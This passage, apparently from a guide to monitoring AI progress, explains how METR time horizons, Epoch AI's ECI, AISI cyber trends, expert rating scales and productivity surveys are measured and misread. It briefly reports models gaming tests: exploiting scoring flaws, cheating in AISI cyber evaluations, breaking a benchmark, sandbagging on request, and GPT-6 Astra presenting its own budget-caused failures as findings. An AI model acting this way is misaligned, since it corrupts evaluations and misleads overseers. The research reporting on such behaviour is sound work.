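2. *Choose a setup.* A model needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. METR picks and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and keeps a larger set for the measurement.
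3. *Run the model.* Each of its six attempts at a task has a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.
4. *Check for cheating.* Automated and manual searches flag runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Several people review those runs and correct the scores.
5. *Fit the curve.* METR relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so that going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 4 hours to 8.
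6. *Read off the horizons.* The same curve gives both the 50% and the 80% horizon, at the task lengths where it crosses those levels.

A model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 2 hours and β is 0.7. The model's chance on an 8-hour task, two doublings longer, is about 20%. Its chance on a 30-minute task, two doublings shorter, is about 80%, so its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs AI to be reliable, and it can be several times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

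A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

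The human times are the weakest part of the measure. METR averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler estimated that including them would lengthen the task times and raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. That would barely affect the doubling time. A more serious problem is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would be wrong. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to each horizon to show whether human time still tracks difficulty for AI.

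### When the tasks become too short

METR has already had to rebuild the measure once. For version 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged the task set and moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical error that affected its figures.

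By May the larger set was also too easy. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. As with the 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra, the model had failed too few tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and without them it has to extend the curve beyond the data.

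The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the slope. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model succeeds on 75% of them. Its 50% horizon is 34 hours if success falls steeply with task length (β = 1), but 73 hours if it falls gently (β = 0.5). The horizon would be even less certain for a better model that succeeded on 95% of the longest tasks.

As of August, the last model added in version 1.1's update log was Early Mythos Preview. METR then listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its list of measured models as a complete record of the most capable ones. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR sometimes skips a release.

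In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's successor to these measurements. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old set, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but that the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can measure more capable models, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so a suite of very long tasks will probably rely more on estimated times, which are less reliable than measured ones. If the new tasks also differ in kind, a change in the trend when the suites switch may come from the tasks rather than the models.

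### Choices that alter the trend

Two analysts with the same scores can draw different trends if they include different models. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three models with ECI values of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. None of them appears in Epoch AI's frontier series, because Claude Fable 5 already had 162.5. An average of all new releases would include them, along with dozens of small, cheap models, and would track the typical new model rather than the most capable one.

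The trend also depends on which model it starts with. Epoch AI begins its frontier with GPT-4 in March 2023, although its data go back to LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days earlier and which has an ECI of 109.7. Because the dataset doesn't include the better models of 2022, starting with LLaMA-65B would create a misleading jump of more than 16 points in under three weeks.

Most leading models also score higher when they can spend more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day with ECI values of 158.7 and 161.7. At 14 points a year, that 3-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. A series that switches from standard to high-effort versions partway through will therefore show a jump that doesn't come from building a better model.

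The record should include cost for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. A monitor of dangerous capabilities should track the best result at any price, because a well-funded attacker could pay it. To learn what small firms can do with AI, it makes more sense to track the best result within a fixed budget.

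The test setup can affect a score more than the model does, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, and so can the make-up of an index. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 61 on its index. Days later, after it revised the index, Astra scored 53, 6 points ahead of Sol. Anyone who compared the new 53 with the old 61 would have concluded that OpenAI's models had got worse. Models can also find ways around a test. Stewart mentions that Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Before accepting a sudden rise in scores, someone should read a sample of the runs behind it.

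Most public trends date a model by its release, but companies use their models internally before then. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, relays an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. At the ECI's recent rate, that is about 2 points, less than the uncertainty in most frontier scores. A constant lag distorts a trend very little. If companies began to hold models back for longer, however, the public trend would flatten while capability kept rising, so a monitor should record the date of first internal use wherever a company discloses it.

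## Telling whether the pace has changed

When a capability trend steepens, progress may have jumped once and gone back to its old pace, settled at a faster steady pace, or begun to get faster every year. These three cases can look identical at first. Suppose an index normally gains 8 points a year, and one year a new training method adds a one-time 6 points. The index gains 14 points that year, just as it would if the pace had permanently risen to 14 points a year.

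| End of year | One-off jump | Steeper slope | Growth that keeps steepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 2 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 136 | 142 |
| 4 | 138 | 150 | 168 |

An analyst could not distinguish the columns at the end of year 2 with any statistical method. A year later they are 6 points apart, about the width of the ECI's interval for a single frontier model. The analyst might still need scores from several more models to be sure.

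### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which examined four measures for a change of pace. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI built the other two for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

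It fitted eight curves to each measure. A single straight line represents no change. Two others allow one change. The first is a line that can bend at one date, and the second is a pair of separate lines for *reasoning models* and all other models, which can show a jump because they can differ in height as well as slope. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The other five curves keep getting steeper, and range from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

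A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that came later:

1. Fit all eight curves to the data up to an early cutoff, which was June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Compare each curve's predictions with the later readings. The measure of error is the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.
3. Add the next reading to the fitting data and repeat.
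4. Rank the curves by their average error.

Epoch AI calculated forecast errors at five distances, from the next reading to 12 months ahead, but decided in advance that only the six-month result would count. Otherwise an analyst could pick whichever distance gave the answer they preferred.

Epoch AI then dropped observations one at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, to see whether the ranking changed. Any curve that outperformed the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials also counted as a top performer. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal test. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of releases wouldn't be mistaken for fast progress, and its main conclusions held in all four.

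Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. These lines showed a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast. But several steepening curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study is much better evidence that the pace rose than about whether it will keep rising.

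Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models and put its turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The curve fitted those data with a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but they did not test it on later readings. They offered it as a plausible alternative and not as a forecast, but it does imply a limit. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. METR's 12-hour estimate came about a month after the paper, and even the low end of its interval was above that ceiling.

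### Work that a program can check

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

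The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Such work suits *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. A program can cheaply score huge numbers of coding attempts, but someone has to judge each attempt at a legal memo or a business plan, and judges disagree. Developers can therefore do far more of this training on checkable work, so progress could speed up there but not elsewhere.

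The shortfall on real work that Hong found fits this explanation, but it measures performance at one point in time, not the rate of improvement. Showing that progress on such work is slower would require giving the same tasks to models from before and after 2024 and having people grade all the results in the same way.

### How the split changes the answer

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how much the ECI frontier sped up. For the earlier estimate, it tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitted two lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest error. For the later estimate, it split the models by type, as in its April study.

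| | Split by date | Split by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower pace, ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Faster pace, ECI points a year | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Speed-up | 1.9 times | 2.2 times |
| When the change came | 8 April 2024 | September 2024, by definition |
| Jump | None possible, as the lines must meet | 4.7 points |

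Both estimates show a large acceleration, but they differ on its size and timing. When the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line. A method that forces the lines to meet can't show that jump. It has to fit the extra points by adjusting the slopes and the date of the change, which may be partly why it puts the change five months before the first reasoning models. The date is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

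The slower pace depends heavily on GPT-4. Stewart notes that it led the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The split by model type starts with GPT-4, so its slower line begins with a year in which the frontier rose by only 0.3 points. Without GPT-4, a line through the remaining nine non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's table rises by about 11 points a year, and the speed-up shrinks to 1.3 times. It would be wrong to leave GPT-4 out, because the flat year did happen, but non-reasoning models were evidently improving quickly during 2024. This suggests that some of the acceleration came before reasoning models and had another cause. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more computing power for each answer, and more reinforcement learning, at around the same time.

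The pace showed no clear sign of changing again by September 2026. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, gives a score of 165.3 for the start of September, with a 90% interval of about 162 to 171 for the next frontier model. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Refitting can move a score by about a point, which wouldn't take Astra outside the interval.

However, this check is slow to detect a change. If the pace had doubled in June, a typical frontier model would not have risen above the interval until mid-November. A public index could therefore easily take months to show a doubling like the one METR estimated for progress inside Anthropic.

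### The doubling time of cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a security weakness. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, for models since late 2024 and at 80% success. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

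Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were becoming too easy to help answer that. Only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered why Mythos Preview might also be ahead of trend on other agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. If Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, it would have brought later progress forward, and the next models should fall back towards the earlier trend. If AI was making Anthropic's researchers much faster, the next models should stay above that trend. Todd thought chance or a large training run more likely, but couldn't rule out the alternatives from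 one model.

An estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which estimated that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The longer period includes the faster growth since 2024, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than the 9.8-month figure suggests, and comparing the two figures understates the acceleration.

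Test budgets can change the estimated pace too. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests that capped each task at 2.5 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text a model processes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a cap of 50 million, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of a large budget, so a low cap hides more of what they can do. A fixed cap still allows fair comparisons, but only at that budget.

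Cheating by models could also distort the measured pace. In July, AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more and testers don't correct for it, some of the apparent progress will come from cheating.

### When the total speeds up and its parts do not

The growth rate of a total can rise even if the growth rate of each part does not. Suppose company A triples its revenue every year and company B multiplies its revenue by ten.

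| Year | A, $ billion | B, $ billion | Total, $ billion | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 181 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 243 | 1,000 | 1,243 | 6.9 times |

The growth of the total is an average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of each year. In year 1 that is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7. Company B's share then rises and moves the average towards 10, which is a *composition effect*. Keeping the weights at their original 90% and 10% removes this effect, and the total then grows 3.7-fold every year.

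Todd found this pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Over the longer run, OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share, but Anthropic's own growth also sped up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's *run rate*, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August.

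Revenue growth has since slowed sharply. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is growth of 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by a little under five, about half Anthropic's earlier rate. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), compared with a reported $65 billion three months earlier. OpenAI's run rate was flat at $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026).

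These figures suggest that the burst of early 2026 was temporary, but a few months of data are weak evidence of either a slowdown or an acceleration. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, so customers' use grew faster than their spending. The two companies also count revenue differently, so it is safer to track each one separately than to rely on their total.

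### A checklist for claims of acceleration or slowdown

- *What exactly has changed?* "Faster" could mean more minutes gained per year or a shorter doubling time. A horizon that doubles steadily gains more minutes every year without any change in its doubling time.
- *Are the readings comparable?* Use the same tasks, scoring, token budget and edition of the index on both sides of the supposed change.
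- *Does the result depend on the split or the start?* Try splitting by date and by type of model, and move the starting point by a year.
- *Could it be a jump?* Fit at least one version in which the lines don't have to meet.
- *Does the new curve predict better?* Fit it to earlier data and test it on later data, at a distance chosen in advance.
- *Does one model carry the result?* Drop each observation in turn, then whole stretches.
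- *Has the mix changed?* For any total or average, look at the parts and recalculate with fixed weights.
- *Would the data have shown a change?* Before reporting a steady pace, work out how large a change would have had to be, and for how long, to stand out from the noise.
- *How far does the claim reach?* A faster pace in code and mathematics is evidence about code and mathematics until someone has measured other work.
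- *What would count against it?* Write down now which values for the next two or three frontier models would make you withdraw the claim.

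## Assessing capability by expert judgement, interviews and hands-on work

Some AI abilities have never had a good test, because no program can reliably score a research plan or a difficult conversation. Other abilities had good tests until models became too capable for them, as happened with METR's time-horizon tasks in May 2026. In both cases, a monitoring team has to rely on people. It can ask experts to rate AI systems, have professionals grade AI's work as they would a colleague's, or interview people who use AI every day.

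Expert judgement can assess a wider range of abilities than tests can, but it is harder to repeat. If one panel calls AI's reasoning "fairly good" and next year's panel calls it "good", the AI may have improved, or the second panel may be more generous. A rating scale with written levels helps if each level describes something a rater can check. For example, "plans an experiment that a senior researcher would approve unchanged" is better than "strong planning skills".

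Raters also need examples of work at each level. To check whether the raters' standards have changed, the team can mix, say, ten unlabelled pieces from last year into this year's batch. If the raters mark those pieces lower than before, their standards have risen, and the new marks understate progress.

Several people should rate each system separately before they discuss it, and the team should keep every rating. For example, one panel of five might rate a system 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another might rate it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both panels have a median of 3, but the members of the second disagree. They may have seen different evidence or read the levels differently, and the team can only find out by asking them.

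A team that follows one field can rate its automation task by task. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026) proposes rating more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated them. (O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.) A fixed list specifies which tasks count, which RAND's indicator for R&D automation did not do.

### The OECD's nine scales

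In June 2025, after five years of work, the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales that rate AI as a whole in nine domains. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales. Three domains concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Two more, language and social interaction, concern communicating with people. The other four are creativity, problem solving, knowledge combined with learning and memory, and critical thinking combined with metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

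Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information in a search engine, and a system at level 5 would match every aspect of the human ability. To place AI on a scale, the experts look for the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. They use benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems where these exist. For most of the upper levels, and for domains such as creativity and social interaction, they fill the gaps with their own estimates. Another 25 researchers reviewed either the whole framework or only the scales in their own field.

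CADE's news item *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* gives the example of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was at level 3 for language. Most people will learn more from "level 3 of 5, where 5 is human" than from an ECI score. Human abilities also change very slowly, so the top of the scale stays where it is while AI improves.

The levels are hard to compare across scales because, as the OECD acknowledges, some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. Level 3 in vision may be closer to or further from ordinary human ability than level 3 in problem solving, so an average of the nine ratings would mean very little. The levels are also too far apart to show how fast AI is improving. A system has to do everything at a level reliably before the rating moves, so AI could improve a great deal for two years and remain at level 3.

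The ratings' biggest weakness is their age. The experts finalised them in November 2024, seven months before publication and before GPT-5 was released. The OECD planned a first update for the start of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts on abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating the indicators as one of the OECD team's two priorities for 2026, but the team doesn't appear to have published new ratings yet.

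In a 2026 paper, the OECD puts the indicators to a second use by mapping them to the abilities each occupation requires and calculating the gap between those requirements and what AI can do. A smaller gap means AI is closer to what the job needs. Gaps calculated from the 2024 ratings will make many jobs look safer than they are. A labour ministry that wants to use the measure should first re-rate the domains that matter most for its decision, even if it can assemble only five or six experts.

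### Official reports and how they state confidence

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. People with doctorates answered AISI's biology and chemistry questions to set a baseline, specialists tried to break models' safeguards, and experts estimated how long software and cyber tasks would take a person.

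AISI's work on laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, shows how to check judgements against laboratory results. AI graders marked model-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a mark below five means an essential component is missing. AISI then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to find out whether a good mark meant that a protocol worked. Few teams have the resources to do this for every rating, but checking even a small sample would show whether their scale measures what they intend.

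AISI expresses confidence mostly through numbers and carefully limited claims. For example, it found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also reports that models can sometimes *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly in a test, when asked to. It has no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously, though its tests may have missed such behaviour.

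Readers can easily forget these limits when they repeat the findings. For example, 4.7 times the odds of success can mean much less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the other group, which is 2.7 times the success rate. AISI also reports that models beat its expert baseline in biology by up to 60%. That figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model scored about 61% and still got many questions wrong.

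AISI's best-known figure is an eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks. The report's main text gives this as an estimated upper bound, meaning that the true doubling time could well be shorter, but the executive summary omits that qualification. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, which was consistent with the main text but made the summary look badly out of date.

Bengio (2026), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Its advisory panel includes people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The report's findings have therefore had unusually wide review, but citing them as the agreed position of 30 governments would be a mistake.

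A broad synthesis of this kind also dates quickly, because its writers must wait for other people's studies and then for reviewers. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had already departed from AISI's cyber trend. A monitoring team needs newer sources to track the current frontier. The report is more useful for questions where the evidence changes slowly, and for checking whether a striking result fits with other research.

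Before using a finding from either report, a team should rewrite it to include its limits. AISI's result on software tasks might become: "By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40% of well-specified software tasks that take a person at least an hour. Experts estimated the task lengths. Confidence is high for tasks like these and low for loosely defined work." Someone reading that entry a year later can see how old the result is and what it covers.

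### Grading AI on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI has argued for repeatedly testing how well AI does tasks that people do regularly, a simple approach that few organisations take. In its first attempt, in February, one researcher tried to hand his own job over to AI, which failed every task.

Epoch AI ran a larger version in October. According to Stewart, six models each got 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new studies. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

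The scoring rubric listed the requirements that Epoch AI applies to its own staff's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

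In one failure to meet the harder requirements, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check on whether the code ran would have missed this mistake, but an experienced researcher would notice it quickly.

Hong published another round in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI.

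Such a gap could have several causes. Models with different strengths can reach the same ECI, and in Lee's breakdown the previous Astra led in mathematics and the previous Fable in software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks involve a good deal of software and hardly any advanced mathematics, so they favour Fable's strengths. They also require skills that the index barely measures, such as deciding what a reader needs to see in a chart.

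Chance probably also played a part. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, a single task going from zero to full marks would move a model's average by 9 points. A second attempt at every task would show how much the scores vary. Having the previous versions redo the November tasks would also help. They tied in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Fable improved at this work while Astra stayed the same.

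Another set of professional tasks put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, despite its weak software engineering. They chose 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and left out industries such as government and real estate. Neither ranking is wrong, but a health ministry would learn more by grading ten tasks of its own than by choosing between them.

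Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. Removing solved tasks saves effort but distorts the average over time. For example, a model that scores 100% on one task and 60% on ten others averages 64%, but its average drops to 60% when the solved task is removed, even though the model hasn't changed. A team that copies Epoch AI's method should therefore keep a separate count of the tasks that AI has taken over, which may be the most useful number in the exercise.

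People should grade work that depends on taste and judgement, ideally without knowing which pieces came from AI. Hand-grading takes far more work than running a benchmark. Using AI graders would reduce that work, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. AI graders may be acceptable where a team can check their marks against an outside fact, as AISI did in the laboratory.

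### Developers' estimates and measured times

The best-known evidence on self-reports comes from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Most of the tasks would take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

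The developers believed that AI had cut the time they spent on the tasks by about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR offered several explanations for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex and had unwritten conventions that AI didn't know, and much of its output needed fixing. The developers may also have been too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. All of these explanations depend on the tools of early 2025 and on people working in code they knew well, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about other programmers and even weaker evidence about AI in late 2026. For surveys, the important result is that the developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

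METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in completion time:

| Group | Change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
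| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks AI now speeds developers up, probably by more than these estimates, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

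One developer described not submitting tasks to the trial if they would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving will be 10%.

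METR's timing data alone would have suggested that AI still made little difference. Surveys and interviews showed that this was misleading because people had kept some tasks back. They could tell METR which tasks these were because they remembered withholding them, but people are much worse at estimating how long a task would have taken under conditions that never occurred. An interviewer should therefore spend most of the time on what people did, and ask for examples before percentages.

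### What went wrong with a staff survey

AI companies also use their employees' judgement in deciding how dangerous a model is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

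METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed it, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

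According to METR (2026), the surveys in Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while a later one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. If all 19 people in a random sample answer "no", the share of "yes" in the whole company could still be as high as 15%, and one miscounted answer would change the survey result by 5 percentage points.

Coarse questions are a problem even in a large sample. If a company asks only whether AI could fully replace a researcher, employees can keep answering "no" while AI doubles and then triples the speed of their work. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's whole argument, saying it didn't account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Framing can also bias answers, for instance if employees know that a "yes" might delay a product.

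### Asking better questions

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, trying to improve on earlier work mainly by separating speed from value. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. That is a large gain in speed, but the researcher would never have spent two days on it, and the dashboard may not improve the project.

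METR asked respondents three questions about value: how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. An answer of "half" to the last question means a twofold gain. The median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. A company that asks only about speed, as many do, will therefore get a much larger number from the same people.

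Even the lower figures may be too high. METR checked the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the trial were taking longer with AI than without it. The trial studied a different group and used a different measure, so both results can be true, but the difference is a reason for caution.

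Consistency checks can't show whether respondents' answers are accurate. METR removed 10 of its 359 respondents because their answers conflicted or made no sense, and found the rest moderately consistent. This shows that their beliefs are fairly stable, but the beliefs of the developers in the 2025 trial may have been stable too. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks.

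METR recommends that AI companies define precisely what they want to measure, survey enough people, and question managers or productivity researchers, who may judge their colleagues' output more soberly than the colleagues do. It also wants to survey the same people again. They predicted a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027, so a survey that month would show how their prediction compares with the gain they report.

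The table applies the lessons of the trials and the surveys to some common questions.

| Common question | Better approach |
|---|---|
| How much faster does AI make you? | Ask how long last month's work would have taken without AI if it had to be equally valuable |
| Could AI do your job? | List ten concrete tasks and ask which of them AI finished last week without corrections |
| How long did that take you? | Have people log their start and stop times, and note when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running |
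| Is your team more productive with AI? | Give the tool to some teams a few months before others and compare their output |

Existing records can supplement the logs. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of work. If the estimates are right, no one could have done that much in a day without AI. Because the estimates come from AI models, a team using this method should have engineers check some of them.

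Code volume is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. A company could test whether the code is as good by having engineers compare old and new code without knowing when it was written.

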